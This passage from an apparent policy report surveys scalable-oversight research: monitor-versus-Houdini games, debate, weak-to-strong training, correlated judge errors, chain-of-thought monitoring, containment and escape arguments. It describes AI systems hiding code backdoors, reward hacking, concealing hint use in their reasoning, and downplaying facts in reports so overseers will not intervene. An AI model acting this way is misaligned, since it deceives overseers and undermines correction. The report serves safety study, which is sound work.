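Requiring several signatures protects against abuse by one authority, but not against authorities acting together. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could jointly decide how much computation everyone else may use, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues would let more countries join the Council, but only if the first two members agreed.

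### The political position in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a compute cap, and their current talks would not set one. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

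These measures resemble the early stages of the gradual path that Scher and colleagues outline. On that path, the two governments would next tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits on training.

Trump is the more immediate obstacle. The Straits Times reports that when he agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Aguirre's sequence begins with a pause requested by the US government, so it could not start under this policy.

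Pressure from within the industry has not led to a compute cap either. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and does not include one. Amodei's proposals for slowing progress would tie restrictions to capability rather than computation.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but believe it would exist if world leaders understood the danger. Aguirre thinks opinion will probably change only after intense campaigning or a serious disaster caused by AI. Waiting would make enforcement harder, because chips would spread to more places and governments might start building secret data centres. Governments could now begin tracking chips and funding research on tamper-resistant controls, without first agreeing on a cap.

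## How the success of oversight changes with the capability gap

A government has little reason to limit compute if overseers can supervise systems much more capable than themselves. They plausibly can't, but policymakers also need to know how quickly supervision gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models of different strengths play games against each other.

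### Oversight as a game

In each game, one model plays the overseer and another plays a system that tries to get past it, which Engels and colleagues call the Houdini. They recorded how often the overseer won for each pairing of up to 14 models. They then gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the Houdini. An overseer with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

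p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. It wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a game, E, to depend on general capability, g, in three stages:

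- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

A model with general capability below g₁ is too weak to play the game properly, so a little more capability doesn't improve its skill. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of capability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has found this method, being smarter doesn't help it. The results roughly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

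The final flat stage matters for the debate about limits because, if both sides can reach the ceiling of an oversight task, the capability gap can grow without making oversight harder. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. It is unclear how many real supervision tasks have a ceiling that people can reach. The study's forecasts for its four main games assume that neither side has reached one.

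### What happened in the four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates a player each night, and the survivors talk and vote someone out each day. The villagers are the overseers. Both sides played better as their general capability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, acting as the overseer, decides which is right. Greater capability helped judges but not debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other. The pattern held for three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

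In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program and the overseer inspects the result. The Houdini wins if the program still passes its original tests, fails on an input the Houdini has chosen, and doesn't arouse the overseer's suspicion. The Houdinis gained much more from capability than the overseers did. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a fault that worked but were no better at hiding one, so the result reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

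In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped. More capable monitors did better, but the escaping AI did about equally well at every level of capability.

Overseers therefore gained more from capability in three of the four games. This is encouraging if overseers and the systems they supervise improve together, but less so if overseers fall behind, because overseers whose skill depends heavily on capability also lose more when they have less of it. For example, if each point of general capability adds two points to an overseer's rating, an overseer 400 points less capable than the system would play 800 points worse than one that matched it.

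### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, a developer can cross the capability gap in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Engels and colleagues assume that the chain works only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance. For each game, they looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. This table gives the results when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

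| Game | Best chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rate is far higher in Debate than in the other three games, but so is the rate expected from chance. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. Oversight was therefore unreliable in all four games at this gap, and success rates were lower still at larger gaps.

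To see why the number of steps matters, suppose that both slopes are 1, so each point of general capability adds one point of skill for both overseers and Houdinis. The final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, but only 300 points ahead of it in the game. Overseers must therefore have a 200-point advantage in the game when the two sides are equally capable.

With n equal steps, each system is 500/n points more capable than its overseer. After subtracting the overseer's 200-point advantage, its lead in the game is 500/n − 200 points. The chance that every step succeeds is

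P(n) = [1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400)]^(−n)

| Steps | System's lead in the game at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. Adding a third step raises that chance from 43% to 55%, which isn't enough to make up for having to succeed a third time. However small the steps become, the chance at each one can't exceed 76%, which is how often an overseer beats an equally capable system in this game, so a long chain will almost certainly fail somewhere. With 20 steps, the overall chance of success is about 0.2%.

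The benefit of extra steps depends on how much the game favours overseers. If it gave them no advantage, one step would succeed 5% of the time and two steps 4%, so splitting the gap would lower the chance of success. If it favoured them by 500 points, the chance would rise from 50% with one step to 66% with three. Nested oversight can extend only an advantage that overseers already have. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and where capability helps the overseer more than the system.

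Supervising in small steps also requires models at closely spaced levels of capability, and time to check each one before building the next. A company that jumps to a much stronger model has to supervise it in a single step. This is a better argument for staged development, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes, than for a permanent cap at any level.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each generation had a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that developers were still in control would fall below half after seven generations.

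### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers told the models in these games to deceive or escape, and a system that actually had those goals might behave differently. Wargames is the least realistic of the four, because the outcome depends on what one narrator model judges plausible. The same invented scientist, apparently a character from a chat website, turned up in 12% of the games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and that the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people.

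The experiments took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The slopes may be different for agents such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do much that GPT-4o could not. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings also spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations.

Chatbot Arena is a doubtful measure of capability because voters may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. By the Elo formula, GPT-4o's 274-point lead over Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, means that voters would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 83% of the time. The difference would probably be much larger on hard programming problems, because both models can answer many ordinary chat questions well enough. The study also had no human overseers, so its results don't show how many points separate a person from a given system.

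The assumption that every step must succeed could be too pessimistic, because a developer that discovered a failure later might be able to retrain the model. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the two-step chain in the example could succeed as often as 43% of the time instead of 18%. In one respect, though, the calculation is too optimistic, because it treats a model that has passed one test as trustworthy enough to supervise the next model.

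For these reasons, the percentages are poor estimates of the risk from any real system. The study provides stronger evidence that the effect of a capability gap varies greatly between tasks. A regulator that wanted to limit how far systems exceed their overseers would have to measure the gap separately for each important kind of supervision, because a single overall score could hide a dangerous weakness in one.

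### When checking is easier than producing

Anyone can check a completed sudoku, however hard it was to solve. If checking an AI's work is often much easier than doing it, overseers may be able to supervise systems far more capable than themselves. Debate is an attempt to extend this idea to work that nobody could check in full.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large, complicated change to some software. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends its code by tracing what the function does, and the second disputes only the step where the function calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

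Computer scientists have shown that, in principle, a debate between two ideal debaters would let a judge who can do only quick calculations decide any problem in a class called PSPACE. Roughly, these are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) argues that the judge doesn't have to read much either. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

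This result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so the honest one can always find the mistake. A real debater might not, because a dishonest opponent can divide an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in both theory and experiments.

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed solution. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then has to choose an estimate and show it is wrong. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show which of them is too low. An honest estimator can therefore win, on average, without much more computation than its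 opponent.

But the method also rejects some correct arguments, because it accepts an argument only if it is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims would not much affect the conclusion. An early version of the proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a method for stable problems that performs at least as well as any other that uses only people's answers and not how they reached them.

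These theorems show that a judge can be much weaker than the debaters and still reach the right answer, if the question can be broken into small pieces that the judge can decide correctly. That is realistic for a dispute about a software library. It is much harder to see how to do it for a question such as whether a company's long-term plan is good for its customers, where people may disagree about the small pieces too.

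### Debate with weak judges

Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so the debates corrected some mistakes. But guessing would be right half the time, and 57.6% accuracy is too low for safety decisions.

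Reading the debates did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer one explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could verify. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because a judge has little to learn from a critic that is no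 better at the task.

In this arrangement, a capability gap can help the overseer, because the critic is more capable than the judge and works on the judge's behalf. The benefit would disappear if the critic and the proposer cooperated against the judge. Engels and colleagues raise this possibility for advanced debaters, but their experiments don't test it.

Developers could also use debate during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to satisfy the judge with wrong answers (reward hacking), so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers based the rewards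 on the correct answers.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They also had to limit the length of the critic's arguments, because otherwise the critic won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. The judge still had weaknesses, and debate worked only after the researchers adjusted the rules to stop either side from exploiting them.

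The best oversight format may depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges seem to find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to decide between two clever arguments. But a judge who relies on the models' agreement can be misled if both have made the same mistake.

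### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers often correct a system by training it on an overseer's judgements. If the system could only copy the overseer, it would also learn the overseer's mistakes.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose answers it was trained on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that they trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from one at the level of GPT-2, and that the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between the two. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the weak model's answers mainly show it what the task is.

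*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of smaller models, each made up of a supervisor and a larger student. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and the students improved from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on the supervisors' answers. Training on the correct answers instead would have brought the students to 86.3%, so weak supervision closed just under half the gap between the supervisors' score and that one. Because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks and began with higher scores than their students, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the supervisor is worse at the task from the start.

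The student models improved most when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found a larger improvement when the two models were closer in size. These findings are compatible because two equally capable models can still make different mistakes. The best supervisor would then be nearly as capable as the student but have different strengths.

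*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* explains why a strong model (the student) benefits most from a moderate number of examples from a weaker one (the teacher). With too many, the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A mathematical analysis in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as data grows, but not when the teacher is making the best possible use of its data.

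All these experiments measured success against correct answers that the researchers already had. A real overseer would not have those answers, so it might be unable to tell whether a system it trained had learned to avoid the overseer's mistakes or only to please the overseer.

### Mistakes that overseers and systems share

One way to reduce the capability gap is to use another strong AI system as the overseer, but this works less well if the two systems have the same blind spots.

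Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

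Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also marked correct answers as wrong when they were mistaken themselves, which led them to underrate more accurate models. A developer who trained a stronger system on such marks would penalise it for correct answers that its overseer got wrong. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias towards models that make the same mistakes as the judge, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

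Using several judges helps less than one might expect. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, their votes contain about as much information as this many independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

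Correlated errors are a worse problem among the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was right more than 90% of the time on a standard test of judging, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

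Frontier models shared far fewer errors with weaker, openly available models, with a correlation of 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% achieved by the three frontier models alone. The weaker judges made different mistakes, but more of them. A developer choosing an AI overseer faces the same trade-off, because a model close to the system's ability will probably miss some of the same problems, while a weaker one will miss others it can't recognise.

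Human judges are more independent of one another than AI judges. Kohli estimates that human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question, about twice as many as the AI panel. Adding people to a panel could catch mistakes that all the AI judges share, though only in the small part of a system's work that people have time to read.

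## How differences in speed and complexity weaken monitoring

As an AI system gets faster, people have time to read a smaller share of its work, and as that work gets harder to follow, reading it helps less. Both problems are central to Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, which gives three arguments that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial because it puts people in conflict with a faster and more capable opponent. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would so far exceed people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that controlling it would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition between companies and countries undermines the safeguards that control depends on.

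### Why a system might work against its overseers

Control can become adversarial even if the system isn't hostile. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if people leave it alone, and a 20% chance that they will stop it first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so it gains from anything that makes people less likely to intervene. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this holds for almost any goal and that the system need not harm anyone. The system might reassure its overseers or leave awkward details out of its reports. A system that valued human welfare would have no reason to get rid of people, but it could still gain by making sure they never stopped it.

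The argument fails if the system benefits from correction. If people stopped it only in the 10% of cases where it was about to fail, and then corrected it, their veto would raise its chance of success from 90% to 100%. *The Veto Variable* therefore limits its claim to systems that consider their goal settled and see no corrective value in an override. A growing capability gap makes a system more likely to see no such value, because a system that is usually right when it disagrees with its overseers has less to gain from their corrections.

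Evidence from current training gives some support to the adversarial view. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The developer's records then look better even though the model's conduct hasn't improved.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed by imagining a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. In Clark's retelling, several working weeks pass every time the executive sleeps. The staff mean well but can't keep waiting for decisions, so they find ways around the executive until the company more or less runs itself.

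Aguirre suggests elsewhere that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. The table shows how much time would pass for a system at 100 times human speed.

| What the overseer does | Time that passes for the system |
| --- | --- |
| Reads a report for an hour | 4 days |
| Sleeps for eight hours | 33 days |
| Holds a review once a week | 700 days, or nearly two years |

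If something goes wrong at a random moment between weekly reviews, the system will, on average, work for another 350 days by its own clock before the overseer finds out. The overseer may then be unable to undo the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that it may be impossible to roll back an agent's work if its actions were irreversible.

Chief executives already supervise far more work than they can read, and a company of 100 people also does 700 days of work in a week. But its staff have only a week to react to events and to each other, while the fast system could make a plan, see the results and revise it 700 times in that week. An ordinary company also has auditors and lawyers who work at the same pace as everyone else, whereas the people who might warn the AI's overseer are all as slow as the overseer.

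The comparison works best for tasks that a system can do entirely on a computer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, and that major breakthroughs take months to years. A system designing drugs might think 100 times faster than a chemist, but the cells in its laboratory would grow no faster. Overseers would therefore have more time to notice trouble in drug design than in software development.

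Connecting people's brains to the machine might not close the gap either. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the human part of such a hybrid would eventually lose its share of control because it couldn't keep up. Human institutions could lose control in a similar way. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a much more capable AI authority would gradually displace human government by doing better on more and more problems, without anyone having to seize power.

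### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An overseer with plenty of time can still have too few ways to respond. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. If a regulator faces D distinguishable disturbances and has R possible responses, it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses. The regulator must use at least one response for 100 or more disturbances, and those lead to at least 100 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it would need 1,000 responses.

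*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version with one more term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. K stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator must respond, as insulation does for a heated house. If buffering made each group of five disturbances equivalent, the 1,000 disturbances would become 200, and ten responses could reduce the outcomes to 20.

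Applied to AI, Ashby's law suggests that people will lose control of a system that can do many more things than they have responses for. One objection is that overseers only need to regulate the outcomes that matter. Berrisford, in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, gives the example of a thermostat with a scale of 100 degrees. It can only switch the heater on or off, which is enough because it only has to detect whether the room is too cold. Similarly, an overseer can tolerate 100 different outcomes if all of them are acceptable.

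The assumption behind the law can also fail. For example, an overseer who can reliably switch a system off can stop many different kinds of misbehaviour with that one response. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general truth may lead designers to overlook good controllers. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both descriptions are fair, because the theorem is sound but applies only where its assumption holds. It shows that people can't control everything a more capable system does with a handful of responses, but it doesn't prove that they can't control such a system.

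*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states that a regulator must be able to choose the right response, and that without knowledge it would have to act blindly. Even someone whose only choice is whether to switch a system off has to recognise when it is dangerous.

Chin and colleagues distinguish a regulator's intrinsic variety, roughly the capacity it has, from its effective variety, the capacity it can use in practice. They point out that control also depends on how often a regulator can intervene and whether its decisions use all its power. A safety team that meets once a week may have the same ten responses as a team on permanent call, but against a system running at 100 times human speed, it can use them only once every 700 days of the system's time.

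### What ants could ask of people

Overseers may also lack the concepts to understand what they see. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by those humans. He assumes the humans do what their alignment requires and asks whether the ants would be satisfied.

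In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants would prefer to have no humans at all, but they have no concept of a farm and nobody could explain it to them. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to provide information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants die of a fungus.

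Even with better understanding, the ants would still need to give instructions that make sense. If they allow only actions that an ant would recognise, humans can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. If they protect the ant hill and allow everything else, humans spread through the galaxy to protect ants that can never leave Earth. The ants might instead ask for whatever they would want if they understood what humans understand. A human council then has to decide whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. That question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature.

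*ARCHES* similarly distinguishes comprehension from instruction, which it defines as people's ability to tell a system what to do. Monitoring mainly helps with comprehension. It might expose the anteater farms, but the council couldn't use it to learn what ants want from space travel.

The ants could have detected the harm from the farms by counting how many ants the anteaters ate, even without understanding how the farms worked. People can likewise watch for deaths, missing money or power cuts without following a system's reasoning. This works if the harm shows up in something they already measure, and early enough for them to act.

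Conitzer also admits that AI may never be as far ahead of people as people are of ants. With language, culture and some help from AI, people might follow its work after enough effort. He finds this fairly plausible but sees no basis for confidence, noting that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. Engineers nevertheless use it to design lasers and computer chips, which offers some hope. He thinks it more realistic that dangerous systems will at first be far better than people at some things and worse at others. Ordinary oversight could still be useful against such systems.

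### Reading a model's reasoning

Current reasoning models write out much of their thinking in human language, which gives people one advantage over Conitzer's ants. An overseer can check this text for signs of trouble, provided it is readable and reflects how the model reaches its answers.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second condition in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the written reasoning. On most tasks they studied, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

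*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models mentioned the hints they used less often on harder questions. However, a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so overseers may do better on long tasks that a model can complete only by working through them in writing.

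In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), however, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most of the frontier models they tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. A developer could sometimes get similar capability and better monitoring by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, though this used more computation overall. A cap on training compute would push developers towards smaller models that reason for longer, so it might help overseers even if it did little to limit capability.

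These studies suggest that readability depends on how developers make a model more capable, and doesn't simply fall as capability rises. But they all predate the strongest current systems, and in September 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

Overseers also have to keep up with the text a model produces. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute. It would take nine people, each reading 250 words a minute, to read the output of a single conversation as it appeared.

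### Sampling, summaries and slower operation

Overseers can check a sample of a system's actions instead of reading everything. Suppose they check a random 2%. The table shows their chance of catching at least one bad action, depending on how many bad actions there are and how well the overseers recognise them.

| Bad actions | Overseers recognise every one they check | Overseers recognise one in ten |
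| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 150 | 95% | 26% |

Checking a sample of a system's actions is a good way to find repeated misconduct, as long as the system can't predict which actions people will check, but it is nearly useless against a single disastrous act. A capability gap makes sampling less effective in both cases, because overseers will fail to recognize more of the bad actions they check.

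Automatic summaries could cover all of a system's work, but a report on 700 days of activity that takes an hour to read has to leave out almost everything. Whoever writes the report decides what the overseer learns. If the system writes it, the overseer is as dependent on the system as an executive is on staff who write all the briefings. Another AI system could write it, but might share the first system's blind spots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people may approve decisions they can't adequately evaluate, and a well-written summary would make it easier to do so.

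In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak nevertheless sees AI monitoring as a way for people to stay in control. Barak would also use trustworthy AI systems to keep untrustworthy ones below the level where they could endanger the world. By thezvi's account, this would require capping the rate of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

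Slower operation would address the speed difference directly, since a weekly review of a system running at human speed has to cover only a week of human-speed work. Aguirre proposes his inference-rate cap partly to keep AI from operating too quickly, but the cap is too high to prevent this in every system. By his estimate for the original GPT-4, running a model of that size at 100 times the speed of human thought would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a three-hundredth of the cap. Slower operation would also not narrow the capability gap, just as the ants would not have understood the anteater farms any better if the farms had taken ten times as long to build.

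Governments could slow decisions instead of computation by requiring human approval before important actions. Suppose a project takes people 100 days of work and 10 days of waiting for approval. A system that works 100 times faster would need 1 day of work and the same 10 days of waiting, so it would finish in 11 days instead of 110. The delay reduces its speed advantage from 100 times to 10 times. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* makes the general point that faster agents have less idle time to absorb delays.

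The delay also makes approvals hard to keep, because a rival that skipped them would finish the same project in a day. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* argues that if human managers only slow a company down, it would have a strong incentive to remove people from its decisions. Some AI developers acknowledge similar pressure on themselves. A statement reproduced by Clark, and backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A law could impose the same delay on every company in a country, but foreign competitors would still benefit from not waiting.

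Approvals work only if a system can't act without them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* concedes that its proposals would fail against an agent that bypassed the controls before anyone responded and immediately used the equipment it had taken over.

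## How containment by restricting access works

Owners use containment to block ways around such controls by restricting what a system can reach and affect. Containment can work even if nobody understands the system's reasoning.

### What owners can restrict

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It can limit the agent in four ways:

- Information: the agent can read invoices but not staff passwords.
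- Tools: it can use the payment software but has no web browser and can't run programs it has written.
- Permissions: it can pay up to £1,000 by itself, and two employees must approve anything larger.
- Physical effects: its computer has no connection to the warehouse doors or machinery.

If one limit fails, another can still restrict the agent. For example, if the agent came across a password, it would still need a tool to use it with. The general rule, which security engineers call "least privilege", is to give a person or program only the access the task requires.

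An owner could go further and seal the system off completely. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* gives the example of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but points out that nobody would then benefit from the AI. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". A useful system has to affect the world, even if only through people acting on its answers.

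One proposal is to allow the system only yes-or-no answers. This greatly limits how much information it can send, but twenty such answers can still pick out one message from about a million. The restriction would also make the system nearly useless for a job like designing a drug.

If the owners instead let the system describe a molecule, chemists have to decide whether to make it. Containment keeps the system from running the laboratory, but the decision depends on the chemists' judgement, which is less reliable when the system is more capable than they are. They can at least test the molecule on cells before giving it to anyone.

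### Vinge's prisoner

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only a limited data connection to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free, given some years of their own time.

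At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. A master who took three minutes to read a message would give the prisoner more than five years to plan the next one.

The prisoner in Vinge's argument thinks faster than its masters but is no cleverer. Vinge calls a mind that differs from a human one only in speed "weak superhumanity", and doubts that a thousand years of fast thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight. Because his argument concerns only speed, it supports a cap on the rate of inference more than a cap on training.

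The prisoner also needs masters who follow advice they haven't understood. Extra time helps the prisoner look for advice that seems harmless and isn't, but the only way to find out how the masters react is to send a message and wait. If they took a day to reply, the prisoner would wait about 2,700 years for each answer, and so could think at length but do very little trial and error.

Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind instead. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the dangerous one. Competition also discourages containment, since every restriction on access rules out some useful work.

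### The proof that no program can detect all harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (final version 2021), by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that total containment is impossible in principle, however fast the overseers are. The argument builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

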